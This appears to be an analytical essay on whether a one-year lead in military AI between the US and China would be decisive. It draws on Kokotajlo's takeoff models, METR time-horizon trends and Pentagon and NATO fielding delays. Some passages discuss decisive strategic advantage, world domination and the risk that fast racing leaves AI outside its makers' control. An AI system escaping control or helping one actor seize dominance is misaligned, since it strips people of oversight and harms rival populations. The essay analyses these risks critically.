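# Does a one-year lead in military AI give a decisive advantage, and how does such a lead erode?

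## What counts as a lead and what counts as decisive

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence reports, steer drones, find weaknesses in computer networks and draft plans. Much of the underlying technology comes from commercial laboratories, and those at or near the front of the field are in the United States and China. Writers on strategy mostly agree that AI will affect the military balance between the two countries, but they disagree about how much advantage a lead of about a year would give.

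Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest estimate in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought a few months' lead might be decisive if progress were fast enough.

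In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) granted that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as people), would bring real military benefits. But he judged that the advantages of getting there first would be "comparatively limited".

This disagreement is partly factual and partly about definitions. One author discusses superintelligence and the other AGI, which is less powerful, so they don't have quite the same lead in mind. "Lead" and "decisive" also have several meanings each, and a claim that is plausible under one meaning can be far-fetched under another.

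### Three ways to measure a lead

The *clock-time lead* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Most published estimates take this form, and they usually compare *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, put US frontier models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026, while calling such estimates uncertain. It argued that tighter controls on chips and on copying could widen the gap to 12–24 months, so that China would match an American model of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. A one-year lead is therefore the low end of the range the company hopes for. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for those controls, which is a reason to treat the 12–24 month estimate with some care.

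A clock-time lead is harder to measure than it sounds because it is defined by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. An analyst can look up when the leader first had what the follower has today, but a follower that took nine months to close the last gap may need six or twenty months to close the next.

The *capability lead* is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's on the same date. A one-year lead can mean a small or very large capability lead, depending on how fast the technology is improving. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to the coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The shorter lead can match that edge only if AI gets through decades of military research in a year or two.

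*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two limiting cases. In one, AI improves gradually as developers put in more resources. In the other, it improves abruptly, and a small lead in reaching some threshold might be decisive. What the paper calls "spiky" AI falls between the two and has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cyber-security. A state with spiky AI could be far ahead of its rival in hacking but level with it in logistics, so no single number would describe its lead.

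The follower's position matters as much as the leader's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI could plausibly overwhelm competitors who have only today's systems, but still fail against those who are slightly behind. Comparing a superintelligent military with a present-day one therefore shows little about a one-year lead, unless the follower would make no progress during that year.

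The *fielded lead* is the clock-time lead in systems that armed forces use, as opposed to models that laboratories have built. A state that is ahead in the laboratory can be behind in the field. Suppose a laboratory in state A finishes a model that can plan the resupply of an army corps, and a laboratory in state B matches it twelve months later. A's army spends thirty months testing its model, connecting it to its own data and training staff officers to use it. B's army does the same in ten months. Counting from the day A's model was finished, B's corps get their planning system in month 22 and A's in month 30, so A is eight months behind in the field despite its one-year clock-time lead in the laboratory. These dates alone don't determine A's capability lead on the day its model was finished, because B's best model at that point might have planned resupply almost as well or might have been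 useless at it.

In the less welcome of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, but China adopts AI faster across its economy and military, and the balance of power shifts in its favour.

The follower can also use models built abroad. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. If companies in the leading state release such models, the follower's army can start working with them the same day, even if its own laboratories are far behind.

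### Decisive for what outcome

A *decisive advantage* is one large enough to settle an outcome, so whether a lead is decisive depends on the outcome in question. The literature on AI considers three outcomes, and some require a much larger advantage than others.

The easiest kind of decisive advantage to picture is one that wins a campaign. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the Gulf War coalition needed 100 hours of ground fighting. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks destroyed. That advantage, over a country without nuclear weapons, decided who would hold Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power in Iraq for another twelve years.

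A state strong enough to win a war against a nuclear-armed rival may still not dare to fight it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give the example of an all-out war with China, which the United States might eventually win but would not risk a major American city to win. To disarm such a rival, the leading state must destroy or intercept enough of its nuclear weapons that the rest cannot do intolerable harm. To coerce it on anything vital, the leading state must at least persuade its government that holding out would be worse than giving in. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make a disarming strike possible, but Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting one.

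Katzke and Futerman's term "decisive military advantage" has this nuclear meaning. They set two conditions for it. First, AI would have to produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, since with gradual gains other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the danger early and interfere. Second, AI would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation credibly. They tie the term to superintelligence because of the first condition, since AGI that spread gradually through economies, as earlier industrial technologies did, would leave rivals time to keep up. They do not claim that either condition will hold. They adopt the assumptions of people who favour a race to superintelligence and argue that those assumptions imply racing is extremely dangerous.

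The third outcome is world dominance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the holder as able to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" indefinitely. By that definition, a one-year lead gives a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader uses the year to stop the follower from catching up.

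What counts as decisive also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz gives the extreme example of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose people have stone-age technology. Outsiders have failed to establish contact with them, despite a gap in power wider than any between modern states. The analogy is weak, as the essay partly concedes, because no industrial state stands to gain much from contact. But it illustrates the difference between the power to destroy a people and the power to get what one wants from them without unacceptable sacrifice.

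*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" to sort expert opinion. Under its "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build superintelligence gains such an advantage and can easily neutralise its opponents. Under its "replacement doctrine", AI takes over a large share of human work but gives nobody weapons that prevail over everyone else's. Aschenbrenner is one of the paper's main sources for the dominance doctrine. Weisiger's essay, published later, is closer to the replacement doctrine.

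In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, and use it to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would combine the threat of that superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI, so that adversaries would do better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. Mateusz takes this to be decisive strategic advantage under another name. His reading has some support, since Amodei hopes the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held at the end of the Cold War. But a state that already had complete world domination would not need to offer its rivals a bargain. "Robust military superiority" fits the coercion of nuclear-armed rivals better, though dominance could follow.

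Within a few paragraphs, Aschenbrenner moves through all three meanings of "decisive", from a victory like the Gulf War to the pre-emptive destruction of a rival's nuclear forces to "complete dominance". A reader can accept the first and reject the other two. How much he and Weisiger disagree depends on the outcome in question. Weisiger agrees that AI would widen the gap between militaries that have absorbed it and militaries unprepared for modern war. He expects real but smaller gains against an advanced military that lacked only AGI. The two views are incompatible on nuclear disarmament and world dominance.

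### The value of being first

*First-mover advantage* is the gain from having a capability before rivals do, as distinct from the gain from having it at all. For example, Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take. If he is right, every army should want AI, but an army that gets it a year before its rivals gains little from being first unless someone attacks during that year.

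Planning software raises the same issue. A military staff normally prepares several candidate plans, called *courses of action*, and compares them before the commander chooses one. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, predicts that AI agents will soon produce these plans in seconds, and that first-mover advantage in using the agents will be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". Quicker and better plans are a good reason to have the agents, but the head start is decisive only if the other side goes without them long enough to lose something it cannot win back.

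### From model to political result

A lead in AI has to pass through five steps before it changes relations between states, and it can shrink or grow at each one. A laboratory trains a model. An armed force turns the model into a fielded system. Commanders use the system to make decisions, and their forces carry out those decisions in battle. A government then tries to use what happened in battle to get a political result.

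A lead in AI can grow or shrink before the military uses the technology. Amadori and colleagues describe adherents of the dominance doctrine as expecting any gap between models to widen by itself once AI does most AI research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, reporting that the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and that this had not produced a durable gap in capability.

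Militaries have often been slow to turn new technology into fielded systems. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, recalls that early laser-guided bombs worked long before American forces used them widely. Testing, quarrels between the services and slow changes in doctrine kept such systems in trials and niche roles for years. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it, and compared an unprepared force to someone at a feast with a wired jaw. Anthropic, however, holds that a regime could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". That seems most credible for finding software vulnerabilities, where the model supplies most of what the attacker needs. It seems less credible for a drone swarm, which also requires drones and people who know how to supply and operate them.

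At the decision link, a modest lead can give a large advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe operations with a "trap" structure, in which a move looks attractive at first and turns out badly only several decisions later. If the harm appears at the eighth decision, a side that can reliably look nine decisions ahead has a large advantage over one that can look seven ahead, but the trap gives it no advantage over one that can look eight ahead. The advantage depends on one side looking far enough ahead to see the trap when the other can't, and a longer lead in time does not guarantee that.

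Opponents adapt in battle, which tends to erode a lead. But an early success can also enlarge it, for example by destroying factories or data centres that the follower needs to catch up. The political outcome depends even less directly on a military lead. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not because it lacked military capacity.

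How much of the chain a lead must survive depends on what it is claimed to achieve. To win a campaign, a country must still have an advantage when it reaches the battlefield. To disarm a nuclear power, it must also use that advantage to succeed almost completely on the first attempt. To dominate the world, it must turn the advantage into the political result it wants against every serious rival, and keep the advantage as they recover.

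## How much capability a year's lead represents

People who think a one-year lead in AI could be decisive usually expect AI to speed up invention so much that one year brings what used to be decades of progress. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) turned that expectation into an explicit calculation in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He later found a mistake in it, and correcting the mistake changes the estimate of how long a leader could stay ahead.

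### Thirty years at ten times the speed

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected advanced AI to arrive gradually, from many competing projects, and concluded that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He granted that AI would arrive gradually (the "soft takeoff" of his title) and borrowed a slogan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

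His first premise is that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. He expressed the gaps in Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. A lead of 400 points means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

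The second premise is that technology will advance 10 to 100 times faster than it did in the industrial era. At that rate, the equivalent of a 30-year industrial-era lead would be between a little under four months and 3 years. A one-year lead would be enough to match that 30-year lead if progress were at least 30 times faster. Kokotajlo took the speed-up from Christiano's slogan and did not argue for it.

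His argument also required such leads to be common and to last. He thought a year's lead was normal for technology projects. He argued that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much as they are. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. A leading project could also live on investors' money for years without selling anything that rivals might copy. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a gradual takeoff would leave one project able to take over the world.

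Kokotajlo called this an argument by analogy, and readers soon found gaps in it. One objected that German tanks sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel because the industry of the time could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo replied that they would have conquered western Europe first, but said he might be wrong. Another reader pointed out that a company could be the equivalent of 30 years ahead in AI software while depending on the same hardware as everyone else. That problem is more serious for armed forces than for software companies. Germany in 1939 had the engines, steel and radios that came from 30 years of progress, as well as better designs. A state with a lead in AI models has no equivalent advantage in hardware until it builds that hardware.

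### Why a lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim that a project could easily keep its lead. He had confused the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, which is a simple form of capability lead, with the clock-time lead. When progress speeds up, the same stock of secret ideas amounts to a shorter clock-time lead.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If the rival's pace rises tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, it can find those 100 ideas in 1.2 months. To stay a year ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

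He used a toy model to explain when this happens. In the model, several projects search for ideas, and each progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. A project that finds an idea can share it with everyone or hoard it, in which case rivals must discover it themselves.

If no project shares its ideas, the leader's advantage in time does not shrink. Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and each doubles its stock every year. The leader is then 100 ideas, or 12 months, ahead. Three years later the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower 800, so the gap has grown to 800 ideas but is still 12 months. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

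In his other case, the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets 90% from public research. Suppose that, after the speed-up, the leader gains 900 public ideas a year and 100 of its own, while the rival gains the same 900 and finds 80. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 120. But the rival is now gaining 980 ideas a year, so it can gain 120 in about a month and a half.

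The result is very different if the leader makes most of the progress itself. Suppose it finds 900 ideas a year and takes only 100 from public research, while the rival gets those 100 and finds another 100. After a year the gap is 900 ideas, which would take the rival four and a half years to close at its current pace. But the rival might not stay at that pace. If its own research takes off once it reaches the level where the leader's did, it will follow the same path as the leader, and the lead will depend on when each side started.

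How a speed-up in AI progress changes the lead depends on how it reaches the follower. Published research, shared tools and cheaper chips help both sides at the same time, which shortens the lead in time. A speed-up that each side gets only from its own advanced models leaves the lead in time unchanged but widens the lead in capability. If the follower can never build such models, perhaps because it lacks chips, it falls further behind in both time and capability.

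Kokotajlo still thought that faster progress reduces the lead a state or project needs, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He gave up the original argument's claim that such a lead would easily survive several years of rapid progress. For a project that produces only a small share of that progress, he wrote, keeping a three-year lead throughout would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. He guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably still have a large enough lead, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

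When a reader asked whether domination might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he conceded that it might. But a given number of secret ideas is a smaller advantage when the leader already has many others. A hundred secret ideas double the stock of a state that otherwise has 100, but add only a tenth to the stock of one that has 1,000.

Christiano raised a different objection, that a company that refuses to sell its best technology earns less, buys less computing power and falls behind companies that trade. Kokotajlo replied that a government could pay for a secretive project out of taxes on the whole economy. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that getting that far ahead would take less and less time if progress accelerated. Their dispute was mostly about companies, so it weakens the case that a leading laboratory would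 gain a decisive advantage more than the case that a leading state would.

### What a year was worth in late 2026

Nobody can count ideas outside a toy model. The closest thing to a measurement of how much capability changes over time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may work for much less time.

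Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months. If horizons double every *D* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead has a horizon 2^(*L/D*) times as long as the follower's on the same date. At the recent pace, a one-year lead makes the leader's horizon about 10 times as long (2^3.33).

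| Clock-time lead | Ratio of horizons if they double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 months | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | about 100 |

A one-year lead at the recent pace therefore represents about as much capability as a two-year lead at the older pace. The best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested had horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they could do jobs that take an expert more than three working days. A follower exactly a year behind on the same trend would have models with horizons of less than three hours, which would struggle with anything longer than a morning's work.

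The doubling time holds up fairly well under reanalysis. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some people failed. Under one assumption the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A 10% error in the November figure would mean that a year multiplies the time horizon by somewhere between 8 and 13. However, in the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more. METR estimated the times for the rest, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

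A model with a tenfold longer time horizon is not ten times as useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

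METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct measurement of the value of a better model. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot with a single task, but it is a reason to be cautious about the larger numbers, because a better model doesn't speed up the part of the work that people do themselves.

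The test tasks mostly involve software, and none measures military power. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

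Military work includes both sorts of problem. An attacker can often tell at once whether code has broken into a computer, so a year's lead in hacking may be worth something like the full factor of ten. There is little reason to apply that factor to predicting whether an enemy will retreat or counter-attack, because a commander can't check the guess as quickly and the enemy may never act the same way twice.

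Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the trend even for AI research. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap alone does not change the value of a year. If every model's real horizon were a thirty-third of its test result, the leader's would still be ten times the follower's. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, a year would be worth less than a factor of ten in practice, though four months at one company is thin evidence for a trend.

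### When a few months might be enough

A ratio of horizons may not show a sudden change in what a state can do. If a model becomes able to find a way into an enemy's air-defence network, a leader with a one-year clock-time lead has that ability to itself for a year. If the ability wins a war during that year, the lead was decisive, even if the leader's models were only slightly better on most other tasks.

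Aschenbrenner has this kind of threshold in mind when he writes in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of months might be decisive. After a rapid *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI research and that research produces still better AI, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from ones far beyond human ability. He suggests that the first superintelligences, even before wide deployment, might disable an opponent's forces by hacking. Hacking matters to his argument because it largely avoids the wait for factories and new weapons.

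His argument about longer leads relies on general speed instead. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or more than ten times the historical pace. At exactly ten times, a one-year lead is worth ten years of progress at the historical pace. To match the 20-to-30-year lead he credits to the Gulf War coalition, a country would need to be two or three years ahead. A one-year lead would match it only if progress ran at 20 to 30 times the historical pace. His range of one to three years therefore covers quite different assumptions about speed, and one year is enough only under the fastest.

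Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, fears that past a certain level of capability, progress would become so steep that a rival only six months behind could never catch up (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*). The rival might then consider bombing the leader's data centres.

Rapid progress alone would not shut a rival out permanently. In Kokotajlo's ramp analogy, a car that starts six months late reaches the top six months late, however hard both cars accelerate. Permanent exclusion would require something else as well, such as the leader using the six months to stop the rival, or the rival lacking the computing power to make the same progress. Schmidt's scenario is a serious worry if one of those conditions holds, and the rival may act on its fear of being shut out before anyone knows whether one does.

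It is also hard to predict where the steep part begins. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) had used time horizons to forecast when AI would take over coding at a leading company, but came to see this method as weak because they did not know what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

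By November 2026 there was some direct evidence of the feedback that these arguments require. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential material at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main conclusion: capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. (The "RSI" of his title is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself again and again.)

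METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times the historical rate. The update stressed that this is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because it applies to the progress of the whole laboratory.

The same 1.7-fold speedup can lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on whether the rival speeds up too. If a leader starts 12 months ahead, measured at the old pace, and only the leader speeds up, it will be 20 months ahead at that pace after a year. If the rival also speeds up at the start of the year, it needs only about 7 months to cover the original 12-month gap. METR studied a single American laboratory, so it's unclear how much AI has sped up research at that laboratory's rivals.

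Based on this estimate, Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on the compounding, and a laboratory that has doubled its speed once has not shown that the next doubling will be as easy.

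Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret parts of the evidence. The estimate still deserves more weight than the arguments of 2019, because METR had access to a working laboratory, while Kokotajlo was relying only on a slogan about the future. It supports the view that a lead can now grow through research done by AI, though how far it will grow can still only be forecast.

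### A rival only slightly behind

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could overwhelm a rival only slightly behind. They suggest that the advantage may depend on how far ahead the leader is. If successive levels of AI capability were numbered, an actor might need to reach level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15. People who favour a race, they write, seem to assume instead that some level defeats every level below it, including the one just before.

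These levels have no units, so we can't tell from them how many fit into a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each level is one doubling of the time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, a one-year lead is a little over three levels, and a lead of fifteen levels would take four and a half years to build up. Gaining fifteen levels in one year would require progress four and a half times as fast as in late 2026. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may find that quite likely, but someone who expects progress to continue at about its present pace has good reason to regard a follower one year behind as a dangerous opponent.

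Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to doubt that a leader would get fifteen levels ahead. If extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. They acknowledge that this might not hold if each generation of AI finds much more efficient ways to train the next. Progress could then outpace the diminishing returns, at least for a while, and the leader could open a large gap.

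They also argue that, even if an intelligence explosion is coming, a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its own AI, and very fast, competitive development makes loss of control more likely. The leader might therefore reach level 30 without controlling the systems that got it there. This is a good reason for a government to doubt that speed will bring it dominance. It should give the follower little reassurance, because AI outside its makers' control could be as dangerous to the follower as to the leader.

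## How a lead in AI models becomes military capability

Time horizons describe what models can do in tests. Before an armed force can benefit from a model, it must obtain the model, clear it for secret networks, connect it to data and weapons, test it, train people to use it and change how units work. The time this takes is the force's fielding delay.

### From release to routine use

In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), told his AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. This deadline covers the early steps in turning a model into military capability. He listed data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing, contracting and hiring as sources of delay.

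Contract terms soon caused more trouble than the technology. The department awarded $200 million contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hegseth's strategy called for "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and the department rejected Anthropic's terms. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

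The ban was hard to carry out. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for now. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report (Sanger, Volz and colleagues, 2026), described the reversal as another example of chaos in the government's handling of AI. The order appears to be a memo of 9 July from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained the memo, noted that contractors had until 1 August just to report where they used the products. Meanwhile the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency's senior officials argued that without Mythos it would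 be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems.

By 10 September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Two weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting of the company (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Replacing one supplier had taken more than six months, which is about how far US experts estimate American models are ahead of China's. The forces still had AI in the meantime, and Michael said that some users preferred the newer OpenAI models. So the dispute created a lot of work and took away access to some of the best models, but it didn't set the forces back six months. Michael thought the Pentagon had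 been wrong to rely on a single model. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that by May eight other companies had agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

A supplier with a contract still needs security approval, called an "authorisation to operate", before its software can run on American military networks. One office may not accept another's approval, a problem that Hegseth ordered his officials to fix. Once software is approved, new versions can follow quickly. An unnamed official told Sanger and colleagues that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

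People may not be able to do much with the latest model even when it is on their network. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, did not let other programs call its models, so the official could not build agents or have the AI work inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a force can meet a 30-day target and still lose most of what a model offers.

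Access to data is another obstacle. American military organisations had been under orders to catalogue their data since May 2021. Nearly five years later, Hegseth had to order them to hand over their current catalogues within 30 days.

AI models are harder to connect to weapons than to office software. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, Jake Steckler (2026), who has served as an Army aviation officer, suggests that adoption could prove especially difficult in physical autonomous systems. A planning model can run in a data centre, and an officer can make the decision. A drone may have to run its model on a small onboard computer while an enemy jams its radio, and its mistakes can kill friendly troops, so it needs much more testing. Hegseth responded to slow testing by accepting more danger. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks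 of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models do not do quite what their users intend. Accepting more danger may shorten the delay, but soldiers who have seen a system fail may refuse to rely on it.

### How long NATO took

NATO has published dates for several of these steps. It bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system brings together data from many command systems and lets AI models work on it. DefenseScoop reported that NATO took six months from outlining its requirement to acquiring the system, one of the fastest purchases in its history, and finalised the contract on 25 March 2025. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO staff built more than 50 applications over the rest of that year.

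After several exercises, Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Maven reached that milestone 15 months after the contract and about 21 months after NATO set out what it wanted. Over 21 months, the time horizons of the best models would grow eightfold if they doubled every seven months, and about 57-fold if every 3.6 months. Maven can run models from different developers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so NATO was not tied to the AI of 2024.

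"Full capability" meant that the software met its requirements, not that every headquarters had learned to use it. In March, as NATO's command in Norfolk, Virginia, prepared to receive Maven, its deputy commander told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". The system later passed 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. But in November, Colonel Arnel David, who runs the project, was still trying to win over what he called the "frozen middle". He said in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals understood the need for AI, but many officers of his own rank preferred to stick with PowerPoint.

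Alliances face a further problem because their members restrict how others may use their intelligence. A country might supply a satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Maven can attach that condition to the image and keep the image out of the targeting software, but governments must first agree to share it. Probasco, Mayo and Kahn (2026) found in *Coalition Operations* that the main obstacles to using such AI in coalitions are political or bureaucratic.

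### Calculating the fielded lead

In the earlier example of two armies adopting a resupply planner, a one-year lead in the laboratory became an eight-month deficit in the field. The general rule, with "model lead" meaning the clock-time lead between laboratories, is:

*fielded lead = model lead + rival's fielding delay − leader's fielding delay*

If a state is 12 months ahead in models but takes 24 months to field one, while its rival takes 12, both forces get the capability 24 months after the leader finishes its model. The leader's fielded lead is therefore 12 + 12 − 24 = 0 months. The table shows this case and others. All the figures are invented except the 15-month delay, which is NATO's.

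| Situation | Model lead (months) | Leader's delay | Rival's delay | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally slow | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Leader takes twice as long | 12 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Leader swaps a new model into a working system; rival is still building one | 6 | 1 | 15 | 20 |
| Rival has the working system; leader is still building one | 6 | 15 | 1 | −8 |
| Both use the same open-weight model; leader is slower | 0 | 12 | 6 | −6 |

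Slow adoption does not by itself erase a lead, although people who doubt the value of a short lead often point out that armies take years to absorb new technology. If both sides need five years to adopt a new model, a one-year lead in the laboratory becomes a one-year lead in the field five years later. The delay hurts the leader only if the leader adopts more slowly than its rival or the rival gains time to copy the model.

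The calculation also shows that a side with a three-month lead in models loses it by taking three months longer than its rival to deploy them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that such a gap "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

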